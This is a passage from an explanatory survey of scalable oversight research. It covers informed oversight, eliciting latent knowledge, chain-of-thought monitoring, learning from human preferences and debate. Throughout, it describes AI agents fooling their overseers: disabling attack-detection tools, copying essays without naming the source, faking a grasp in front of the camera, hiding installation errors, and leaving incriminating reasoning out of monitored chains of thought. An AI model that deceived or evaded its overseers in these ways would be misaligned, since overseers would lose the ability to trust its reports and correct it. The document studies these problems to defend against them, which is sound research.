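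In the other alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what reward the overseer seems to be pursuing from her behavior, and developers train the agent on that reward. If the reward is a learned function that scores the agent's behavior, it is another overseer with the same blind spots. Christiano thought a function that scores states of the world instead might avoid this problem. But this would require an agent built around an explicit model of the world, and he didn't know whether the most effective learning methods would produce such an agent.

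He thought the problem would be fatal for approval-directed agents if nobody solved it, since only the rating they expect restrains them. Taylor and colleagues likewise say that a key assumption behind these agents is that a smarter overseer with time to deliberate can adequately oversee a simpler agent. They reject this as a general rule because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

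Christiano hoped a solution would also protect the overseer from manipulation. He expected that an output could exploit her biases only if she didn't know how the agent had arrived at it. If she learned that the agent had picked a phrase to sway her, she could discount it, especially if she was smarter than the agent.

One commenter objected that the agent may not know about a flaw in the overseer's evaluation either. Training tries out many ways of thinking and reinforces those that earn high rewards. It might reinforce a line of thought about some unrelated subject that happens to trigger the flaw. The agent would have no plan to mislead anyone, and an overseer who read all of its thoughts would find nothing suspicious. Informed oversight gives the overseer whatever the agent knows, so it can't reveal a flaw that neither of them has noticed. An overseer could therefore meet Christiano's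 condition and still make systematic errors that training exploits.

Christiano later added a note saying that by the end of 2016 informed oversight no longer seemed to him the most serious problem. He did not regard it as solved, though, and years later he still described solving it as necessary for iterated amplification, his plan for building stronger overseers out of people and AI assistants.

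### The dispute over a motivating example

In an online discussion of these essays, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI alignment, said he had never really understood why the problem mattered. Christiano had often illustrated it with an AI system that has to create original art, and Dai didn't see why anyone needed such a system. He asked for an example with higher stakes.

Christiano had since written about an agent that defends a computer system against attackers, and in the discussion he explained how it could go wrong. The owner gives the agent a high reward whenever it looks as though no attack has succeeded. The agent therefore searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude that the system is safe, such as disabling the tools that would have revealed an attack. Christiano added that an agent told to acquire resources might similarly convince its owner that he has resources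 he doesn't have.

Dai first suggested that the overseer give a low rating to anything she didn't understand. This would limit the agent to her level, but later versions of the overseer would be more capable and could approve more. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thought intelligent behavior might depend heavily on such actions. An overseer who rejected all of them would get a much less useful agent, and developers with fewer scruples would build better ones. He also questioned what it would mean to accept only actions one understands. Every action has many consequences that nobody foresees, so the overseer can't cleanly separate the actions she understands from those she doesn't.

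Dai next asked why the overseer couldn't judge an action by how similar actions had turned out. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, since the agent may know that a past result only looked good. In the security example, a record of successful defense might mean that the agent had repeatedly fooled the detector. Dai pointed out that people who make their own decisions can be misled by past results in the same way. That is true, but a person who misreads her detector isn't choosing her actions for their effect on it, whereas training an agent on the detector's verdicts pushes it toward actions that fool the detector.

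Another participant compared the agent to a lobbyist or a spy. Such an agent would search for plans that serve some harmful goal, keep only those that will look good to the overseer with a normal explanation, and submit one. Politicians and counterintelligence officers face opponents who work like this, and asking for an explanation doesn't protect them. Dai objected that the lobbyist knows details that the politician doesn't, and that the officer has to watch many suspects and can't see most of what each one does. In Christiano's plan, the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The other participant accepted that the analogy was imperfect and was unsure what would happen with a stronger overseer, but worried mainly that nobody had a convincing account of why things would go well.

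Dai was right about the lobbyist and the spy, whose advantage comes largely from facts that their targets lack. The plagiarist and the oracle model are better replies to him, because the overseer has access to the same books or the same oracle and still can't find the flaw, but neither has the high stakes he asked for. The security example does, but it depends on the owner not noticing that the agent has disabled her tools, and a stronger overseer might well notice. None of the examples in the exchange both had high stakes and clearly showed that a stronger overseer would fail.

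Dai also asked how an agent could come to understand more than its overseer. Christiano answered that training adjusts the agent's internal settings, or parameters, over a very large number of examples, and that the agent absorbs many patterns from them because good reasoning earns higher rewards. The overseer can study the same examples, but nothing guarantees that her explicit methods will recover everything the agent has absorbed, and the agent may be unable to explain what it has learned. Dai suspected that the overseer was at a disadvantage because she lacked memory and judged each new action from the same fixed state of knowledge, and suggested giving her access to past training data. Christiano thought such access was a reason to believe that informed oversight might be possible, though he doubted that she could use the data as effectively as the agent.

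## Attempts to let the overseer learn what the agent knows

An overseer may misjudge an output because the agent knows something she doesn't. The most direct way to get that knowledge is to look at how the agent produced the output. Arbital describes an overseer, B, who sees agent A's thought processes and can therefore use all of A's information. In the plagiarism example, B would see which book A had copied. But B has to understand how A thinks, which is hard if A is a neural network, because its computation is a long series of operations on unlabeled numbers. For the cat pictures, B could make A generate them in a provably random way, which leaves no room for a hidden message. This method doesn't carry over to problems that differ much from steganography.

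Another option is to train a second model to explain A's outputs, and reward it for telling B relevant things that B didn't know. This explainer's reward doesn't depend on A's rating, so it has no incentive to hide a flaw. But it may not detect the flaw. If it sees only the finished essay, it has to search the library for the source, just as B does.

### Paying the agent to explain itself

A already knows how it produced its output, so Christiano considered having A supply the explanation. A submits an output *y* together with notes *z*, and training rewards it for

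B(*x*, *y*, *z*) + λ · Info(*x*, *y*, *z*)

B's rating now takes the notes into account. Info measures how much B learns from them that B couldn't have worked out alone, and λ sets the weight given to that information. But honest notes can lower the rating, and the same agent chooses both the notes and the output they describe.

Suppose A can write an original essay, copy one from a book, or stitch one together from dozens of books and annotate every passage with its source. With some made-up but plausible scores, the rewards are:

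| Submission | B's rating | Info | Reward if λ = 0.1 | Reward if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay with notes | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Copied essay, source hidden | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Copied essay, source named | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Patchwork with annotated sources | 0.20 | 3 | 0.50 | 3.20 |

When λ is small, A copies the essay and leaves out the source, because naming it would lower the rating by 0.95 and earn only 0.1. When λ is large, A discloses everything but writes the patchwork, which is a poor essay with a great deal to disclose. The original essay never wins, because the hidden copy wins whenever λ is below 0.25 and the patchwork wins whenever it is above. The original would need a rating above 0.90 to win at any λ. With other scores a suitable λ might exist, but the designers would have to find it without knowing which essays are copied.

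Christiano later noted that an overseer sometimes needs hints about why an action is bad, and that debate takes this approach further by having a second agent look for faults.

### Spreading the agent's choices

Researchers outside Christiano's own project tried to change the agent's incentives without asking it for an explanation. Jessica Taylor, first author of the 2016 paper with the plagiarized novel, proposed one such change in *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*. Her starting point was that B may rate many different outputs equally highly, which leaves A free to pick a bad one. She wanted to reward A for spreading its choices widely as well as for earning high ratings. In standard notation, A chooses a probability distribution *p* over outputs to maximize

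E[B(*y*)] − α · KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

where *q* is a reference distribution and KL measures how far *p* departs from it. The problem has a single best solution, in which the probability of *y* is proportional to *q*(*y*) · exp(B(*y*)/α). A large α makes A imitate *q*, and a small α makes it chase ratings. If *q* treats all outputs alike, outputs with equal ratings get equal probability, so A mostly submits sound work as long as sound outputs greatly outnumber the flawed ones that look just as good.

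Christiano replied that flawed plans may outnumber sound ones. A sound plan often has to get every step right, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step can vary freely in the others. If there are 100 sound plans and 10,000 with a bug that the overseer can't see, an agent that is equally likely to choose any of them will submit a flawed plan about 99 percent of the time.

He thought measuring the spread was a more basic difficulty. In his oracle model, an agent that uses the shortcut with a random *z* each time produces strings that look as varied as honest ones. A second model trained to estimate the spread can't tell them apart, for the same reason that B can't. Taylor suggested ways of generating outputs that would make the spread easy to calculate, but they rely on running the agent's computation backward from its output. She accepted that they fail when the agent uses a function that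 is easy to run forward but infeasible to reverse. She also had other doubts, including whether any α would be low enough to get good work and high enough to single out one solution.

### Fines for rare detection

Saunders proposed making cheating not worthwhile for A even when B almost never detects it. When B catches A, the penalty is inversely proportional to the chance of being caught, a principle he takes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In the library example, B finds the copied book once in 1,000 attempts. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the expected reward for copying from 0.949 to about −0.05, so A does better by writing its own essay, which gets a reward of 0.6.

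The scheme works only if B has some chance of finding the evidence. Saunders assumed that the designers can describe a set of hints in which at least one would always expose the cheating. For plagiarism, the books in the library are enough. For deception in general, he suggested using every possible string of text up to some length. Most of these would be gibberish, but he noted that a few might be strange enough to convince B that a safe action was forbidden.

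He also assumes that A correctly understands how the fines work. In the oracle model, B would have to guess a 160-bit string, so the fine would have to be around 10⁴⁸. No training run would last long enough for A to receive one, so an agent that learns only from the rewards it gets would keep cheating.

Such fines distort the choices of an agent that isn't sure whether it is breaking the rule. Saunders imagines A choosing between analyzing Shakespeare and analyzing an obscure blog post. So many people have written about Shakespeare that A might reproduce someone's argument by accident, so it picks the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. A also prefers outputs whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect. B could correct for this by adjusting the fine to each output's true chance of detection, but Saunders considers it unrealistic to expect B to know that chance.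 If B deliberately underestimates it to be safe, the fine still deters violations A knows about, but A remains somewhat too cautious.

### An overseer who remembers

Saunders's other proposal, *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, goes back to explanations and removes the penalty for honest ones. B rates the output before reading the explanation, using everything learned from previous explanations, and then rewards the explanation only for what is new. An agent that finds a deceptive trick gets the most reward by using it and explaining it, since the explanation can't reduce the output's rating. If the agent tries the trick again, B recognizes it and rewards neither the output nor the explanation. Each attempt is a separate episode, so the agent gains nothing by saving an explanation for later.

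This is like a software company paying people to report security holes, except that the agent uses each hole once. That is acceptable for essays but not for an action that does permanent harm.

B also has to learn something general from each explanation. If A says only that it copied its essay from a particular book, B learns to rule out only that book, and A can copy from another. Saunders conceded that the method fails if a deception can't be explained in a way that covers similar cases. Training would also be harder, because each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once. And A may be able to carry out a trick long before it can explain it. During that time, A is misaligned and B can't detect it.

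### Knowing whatever the agent can be said to know

In 2019 Christiano returned to the problem and asked what it would mean for an overseer to know everything an agent knows. This requires less than understanding everything the agent does. A linear regression, for example, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though nobody would want to do the calculation by hand. His essay *Towards formalizing universality* gives a preliminary definition of when an overseer meets this standard, a property he calls ascription universality.

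The definition has to identify the agent's beliefs without relying on what the agent reports, since the agent may be hiding them. Christiano allows any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to a computation. For example, one can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it considers lost. But the method must not itself do the reasoning it attributes to the computation. A program that answers yes to every question doesn't know that Fermat's last theorem is true, even though it answers yes when asked. The overseer's own beliefs are the answers she gives when asked.

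Next comes a test of who is better informed. Write 𝔼 for our own expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for the agent's. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

An overseer's beliefs dominate an agent's if we would believe the overseer after learning what both believe. For example, we would accept the overseer's estimate of a 90 percent chance of plagiarism even after learning that the agent put it at 10 percent. A method for building overseers is universal if, for any computation, it produces an overseer whose beliefs dominate that computation's.

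Such an overseer would solve the informed oversight problem as Christiano had stated it. She rewards each action by how good she expects it to be. If the agent picks the action with the highest reward, she thinks it is the best one, and we should agree because we trust her judgment over the agent's and our own. An agent that copied a book knows that it did, so she knows too. One objection is that training might exploit a flaw in her judgment that the agent doesn't know about. Christiano answered by applying the definition to the whole training process, including the selection of an agent from many candidates. This requires much more of the overseer. Even perfect tools for reading the finished agent might not be enough, because a network can store the results of a deceptive search without performing the search itself.

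The definition of universality depends on who is trusting the overseer. A debate that Alice judges isn't universal for Christiano unless he thinks Alice knows everything he knows. An overseer whose arguments are convincing but wrong could also meet the definition. Christiano called the choice of "reasonable" ways to ascribe beliefs the biggest source of informality. He also thought none of the practical overseers he listed, such as people with tools for inspecting a neural network, would plausibly qualify without some further mechanism.

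One of his hard cases is a program that predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom in it. If two people are in the room, the program arguably knows a lot about them, but nothing in it corresponds to a person. An overseer has to find the rules that connect atoms to people before she can use what the program knows.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this translation problem its main subject. The report came from the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Christiano then worked. Its main example is an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the forecast video, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best to them. Many sequences are too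 complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond after covering the camera with a picture of it.

The forecast looks perfect in that case, but the predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, so in some sense it knows about the tampering. The researchers want to ask it whether the diamond is still there, so they attach a reporter, a further part of the network that has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language.

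The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple cases where people know what happened, in the hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts what the predictor knows into human terms. For example, the predictor may represent the diamond as a particular arrangement of matter at certain coordinates, and the translator works out whether those coordinates are inside the vault or in a thief's bag. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever the person is right. But if the camera is filming a picture of the diamond, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

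Data about simple cases can't determine whether training produces the translator or the simulator, and mistakes in the data favor the simulator. If people label 10,000 videos and get 50 wrong, the simulator matches every label, while the translator fails to match the 50 wrong ones. More cameras would make tampering harder, but the researchers didn't want to rely on building enough of them to stop a system that was searching for ways around them. They also considered richer datasets and penalties designed to favor the translator, and for each proposal they described a case in which training could still produce the simulator. This standard is demanding because a single plausible case counts as failure, however unlikely it is. In December 2021 they expected significant progress within a year.

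### Searching models for what they know

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), published almost five years later, still starts from the distinction between translator and simulator. It proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good that oversight is, and then asking it at deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model has never been trained with such an evaluator, so the method relies on it to extrapolate correctly beyond the cases people can check.

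Other researchers look for a model's knowledge without human labels. A method from 2022 searches the model's internal activity for a consistent signal, such as one that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites later work arguing that such methods often miss the model's knowledge because other prominent features interfere. A well-informed person's beliefs would also be consistent, so consistency alone doesn't rule out the human simulator.

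Progress is easier to measure when researchers already know the answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for instance, gave health and lifestyle advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. A smaller model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. One of the most effective techniques was to begin the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let the model continue. Techniques that read the model's internal activity also helped the auditor, though less.

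These results show that an auditor can sometimes uncover what a model knows even when the model denies knowing it. However, the task was much easier than the vault problem. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for and, in the gender test, had only two answers to choose from. The models had also learned to conceal one fact in a particular kind of conversation, which may be why changing the form of the conversation was enough to reveal it.

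Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists among its open problems how to address systematic overseer errors that a model can exploit and how to use a model's own knowledge to tell whether it is being honest. Anthropic's researchers see promise in probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, because a model has trouble controlling that activity. They warn that a probe developed on artificial examples may fail on the model's own outputs.

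### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer who reads it comes closer to watching the agent work than was possible in 2016 without having to interpret the network's numbers. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

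A model's written reasoning can contain information that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on questions with misleading hints. When a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, its final answer did not mention it 55.4 percent of the time. But in 11.8 percent of all cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

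Access to a model's internal activity doesn't automatically tell an overseer what the model knows. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied models reasoning about security vulnerabilities. Probes found evidence that the models represented the relevant information and that it influenced their behavior, but a monitor given the correct answer for reference still did no better than always guessing the more common category. In another test, which used factual questions with hints from a supposed authority, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. An overseer may therefore have evidence of what caused a behavior and still fail to detect it, or the reverse.

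Written reasoning is also less useful if a model can control what it includes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't establish how often Astra hides anything in ordinary use. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. Rewarding models for reasoning that looks good would worsen the problem by giving them the same reason to omit damaging facts as an agent rewarded too little for disclosing them.

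Some newer models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether monitors could still detect that such a model had relied on a hint. Monitors trained on text decoded from the hidden steps caught up with a probe of the model's internal activity on mathematics problems, but not on question answering. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to looped Transformers, a design feature of Astra. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

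## How the 2017 work on learning from human preferences modeled the evaluator

In June 2016, a few months after his essays on informed oversight, Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper on how machine learning systems might cause accidents. It described five practical research problems, including one called scalable oversight.

### Oversight as an expense

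Amodei and colleagues sorted their problems by cause. Scalable oversight is needed when a designer knows the correct objective, or at least can evaluate it, but evaluation is too demanding to do often. In their running example, a robot cleans offices, and the designer wants to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do such an inspection for every training example, so the robot learns mostly from signs that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible.

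Amodei and colleagues' main proposal was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of cases but has to do well in all of them. The agent can learn which easily observed signs predict the detailed evaluation it gets in those few cases, and when they stop predicting it. Amodei and colleagues thought this might encourage transparency. A robot that hides a mess under the rug makes the user look happy, but it also makes the user's expression a worse guide to the true reward, so the robot would avoid this. The argument works only if the detailed evaluation finds the mess. The paper assumes it does, describing the true measure of approval as "reliable but sparse". Christiano's plagiarist would defeat such an evaluation, because a few hours with the essay would not reveal its source.

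Other parts of the paper come closer to addressing the evaluator's limits. A passage on "partially observed goals" describes a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, but there the robot, not the evaluator, has the incomplete view. Another passage describes an agent's incentive to coerce or harm a person who supplies its reward. Neither covers an evaluator who inspects the work carefully and still judges it wrongly.

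Later writers widened the term "scalable oversight". The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behavior. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines scalable oversight as supervising models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites the 2016 paper as one source for this harder version of the problem, although the 2016 paper mainly discusses a limited budget for evaluation.

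### How the 2017 experiments collected judgments

A year later, Christiano and colleagues showed how to reduce the expense. They wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognize good behavior but can't demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and an unhuman body. Their system collected each judgment in three steps:

1. It chose two video clips of the agent's behavior, each 1 to 2 seconds long. It favored pairs on which several reward models disagreed about what the person would prefer.
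2. A contractor watched both clips and picked one, called a tie, or clicked "can't tell". The average answer took 3 to 5 seconds.
3. The system recorded a choice as full weight on the preferred clip and a tie as half on each. It left "can't tell" answers out of the data.

The contractors didn't need to be experts. They got a short description of each task, and those judging Atari games first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to judge only what they saw happen in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

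The instructions for one robotics task, balancing a pendulum, also covered cases where the pendulum was off the side of the screen, which happened often. If one clip showed a pendulum that hadn't fallen and the other showed no pendulum, contractors were supposed to prefer the first. This rule and the "can't tell" button help a labeler who knows she is missing something, but not one who feels sure of her answer when a clip misleads her.

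### From preferences to rewards

To turn choices into rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ is the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for each moment of clip 1, and R₂ is the same sum for clip 2. The exponential function, exp, makes both quantities positive, and dividing each by their total gives the probability that the evaluator chooses that clip. Only the difference between R₁ and R₂ matters. If they are equal, each clip has a 50 percent chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the clip with the higher sum a 73 percent chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the reward model so that these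 probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula allows for inconsistent answers when two clips are about equally good. It also implies that people almost never get an obvious comparison wrong, which isn't true of someone clicking through thousands of pairs. The researchers therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers favor each clip, so the predicted probability becomes

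0.9 × P(clip 1 preferred) + 0.05

and never falls below 5 percent or rises above 95 percent. Suppose one clip leads by 10 and a tired contractor clicks on the other. The original formula treats this as a 1-in-22,000 event, so training would change the rewards considerably to make it less surprising. With the extra term it is a 1-in-20 event, and the slip does little damage.

A later experiment suggests the assumed rate was realistic, if slightly low. An evaluator who answers at random 10 percent of the time gets about 5 percent of obvious comparisons wrong. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reported mistake rates between 5 and 10 percent among its human labelers. Errors at that level had little effect in most games but did significant harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

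The model's error term covers only random error, so it can't represent a mistake that the clips themselves cause. Suppose a robot hand is meant to grasp a ball, and labelers compare clips in which it only seems to do so with clips in which it plainly misses. They prefer the fake grasp in 86 of 100 comparisons. The model treats 10 of those answers as random, 5 on each side, which leaves 81 considered answers for the fake grasp and 9 against. The estimated preference for the fake grasp is therefore 90 percent, which gives it a lead of about 2.2 in reward. Without the error term, the lead would have been about 1.8. The correction for random error thus widens the reward gap created by the labelers' systematic mistake, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only reinforce that mistake.

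### What the human labels achieved

Christiano and colleagues mostly tested their method on tasks that already had a score. They hid the score from the agent during training and used it afterward to measure performance. They also compared human labels with those from a program that always chose the clip with the higher score.

With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, except on a task called Ant, where they did significantly better. The researchers had told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which guided learning well. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The gain therefore seems to have come from a good instruction, and doesn't show that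 contractors noticed anything missing from the true reward.

Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 labels, human feedback usually did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. On the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the true score. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. An agent trained on synthetic labels eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method could learn the game from comparisons of short clips. The researchers suggested that people found the clips confusing and hard to evaluate, which would mean that labelers saw everything in a clip but didn't understand what it meant for the game.

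The comparison between human and synthetic labels is rough. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the other curves average three or five runs. One of the researchers also labeled two of the eight robotics tasks because time was short.

Christiano and colleagues made the evaluator's job easier by removing a penalty from the robotics tasks. The original scores penalized large torques, the turning forces that motors apply at a robot's joints, which a person watching a video can't see. The researchers explained that a reward that depends on something invisible doesn't represent human preferences between clips well. Removing the penalty was reasonable for an experiment on learning preferences, but a real robot's owner would still care if large torques wore out the motors. Without it, the eight tasks no longer tested what happens when part of an action's value is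 hidden from the person judging it.

The method was ultimately meant to train behavior for which no score exists. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips. Another robot learned to run on one leg, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic. The researchers supplied the labels for these tasks themselves and judged success by looking at the result. Looking is enough to judge a backflip, but in a task where good and bad results look alike, the final inspection would miss the same errors as the labels.

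The work succeeded as an answer to the 2016 problem. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

### The robot hand

In the blog post accompanying the paper, *Learning from human preferences* (June 13, 2017), OpenAI warned that the method can do no better than the evaluator's sense of which behaviors look right, and that in some domains agents can learn to trick their evaluators. In OpenAI's example, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

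Neither the warning nor the grasping robot appears in the main text that Christiano and colleagues published in the conference proceedings or in the longer version with appendices. Grasping isn't among the eight robotics tasks. The longer version mentions human labeling errors and disagreement between contractors as possible reasons for the weaker Atari results, and both versions comment on the confusing Qbert clips. Both also warn that an agent can behave bizarrely if the reward model stops receiving new feedback. In Pong, for example, an agent learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. New feedback fixes that kind of error, but in the grasping task the new feedback came from people looking at the same misleading picture.

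OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the video, which made it easier for evaluators to judge depth. This worked because the researchers had already found the deception and knew that evaluators were missing information about distance, which a few lines could supply. An evaluator who doesn't know what she is missing can't ask for the right cue. For a copied essay, that cue would be the source, which she can't find. Visual cues also wouldn't have helped much on Qbert, where people could see the screen but had trouble judging the play.

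The post doesn't report how often the trick occurred or how many labels it took to produce it. It shows that training on human preferences can reward a false appearance even on a simple task with honest labelers, but it gives little evidence of how common such failures are. That question became more important when developers applied the method to language models, whose outputs can be much harder to check than a short video.

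### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Seven years later, Lang and colleagues proved a general result about the robot hand's problem. They kept the Bradley-Terry formula but changed what the labeler compares. In their model, she sees only part of what the agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the behavior that is better on average under that belief. A standard reward model then learns how good behavior looks to her, so training with unlimited comparisons favors the agent that looks best.

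Their main theorem compares the agent that looks best with the one that is best. It assumes that the same events always look the same to the labeler. Any behavior may look better than it is (overestimation) or worse than it is (underestimation). Averaged over everything an agent does,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Suppose training favors the agent that looks best, but another agent has a higher true value. Apparent value minus true value is then larger for the favored agent than for the truly best one, so the evaluator must overestimate the favored agent more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the decrease in underestimation overjustification, because the agent gives up some true value to avoid looking worse than it is.

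In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. To use made-up values, suppose that installation succeeds half the time, and that a success is worth 2, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −1.5, and not trying 0. If the log is empty, the labeler has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

| Assistant's behavior | True value | Apparent value if she suspects a hidden failure 20% of the time | Apparent value if she suspects it 80% of the time |
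|---|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.30 | −1.20 |

A trusting labeler trains the assistant to hide errors. With these values, she has to suspect a hidden failure at least two-thirds of the time to remove the advantage of hiding them. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version and found that the agent's behavior switched exactly where their theory predicted.

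A labeler's suspicion can also reinforce unwanted behavior. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the user prefers a short log. If the labeler tends to read silence as a sign that the assistant skipped the work, the assistant learns to produce a long log that the user doesn't want. The 2017 rule about off-screen pendulums was a form of suspicion, though a fairly harmless one if it only encouraged the agent to keep the pendulum in view.

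The theorem describes what training rewards, but doesn't predict how often real systems will behave this way. It depends on the labeler not knowing how the agent behaves in general. If she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal, much as in Christiano's idealized case of two perfect Bayesians. Real labelers are further from that ideal than the model assumes, since nobody forms probabilities over every possible sequence of events. Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in their model.

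### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré use the robot hand again to explain how developers could reinterpret feedback if they knew what labelers believed. A labeler who approves of a fake grasp because she thinks the hand is holding the ball has shown that she values grasping. Developers who know her belief can attribute her approval to grasping and reward that in future. This correction requires someone to know when her view has misled her, but unlike adding the white lines, it doesn't require improving that view.

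Lang and colleagues prove that even when the labeler's beliefs are known perfectly, her choices can fit several different sets of values, some of which would lead to bad behavior. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so her choices can't show how she would value the two cases separately. The researchers tested the correction in four small simulations where standard training had failed. It found the best behavior in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback hadn't determined which behavior was best.

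Lang and Forré also extend the theory to people who see everything but can't judge it. Someone may read every line of a mathematical proof without being able to tell whether it is correct. They describe behavior by its features, such as "the proof is correct" or "the hand is holding the ball", and distinguish the features that are present from those the person believes are present. Their model therefore covers both the Qbert labelers and those who watched the robot hand. Since nobody has a full list of the features people care about, Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate people's beliefs. Their paper is theoretical, and they call this proposal preliminary.

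Other papers study cases that the 2024 theorem leaves out. Lang and colleagues assumed that the agent's actions don't directly change what the labeler observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an AI assistant that can choose an action that leaves the person with less information than another available action would. *RLHS* (2025) examines people who mispredict how an AI system's advice will affect them later.

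In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a monitor that reads the complete record of the agent's actions and reports deception. A separate verifier checks each report before the agent receives a penalty. They prove that honesty is then the agent's best choice if the penalties outweigh what it could gain by deceiving and the verifier's errors stay below a fixed limit. The second condition again requires a judge whose mistakes are small, even on the outputs that training leads the agent to produce.

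## Debate and the human judge

An overseer who can't find the flaw in an AI system's output might still recognize it if someone pointed it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed using a second AI system to do this. Two agents argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. Because each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors, the researchers hoped debate would let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

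### How a debate works

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, so neither agent benefits from letting a false statement pass.

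Debates are needed only during training. A user who later asks a question can take an agent's opening answer. A reward model trained to predict the judge's verdicts can decide most debates, which saves her time.

In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, he wins. After the opening statements, the judge would have picked Bali without thinking about her passport, and after Alice's objection she would have picked Alaska without knowing about the expedited service.

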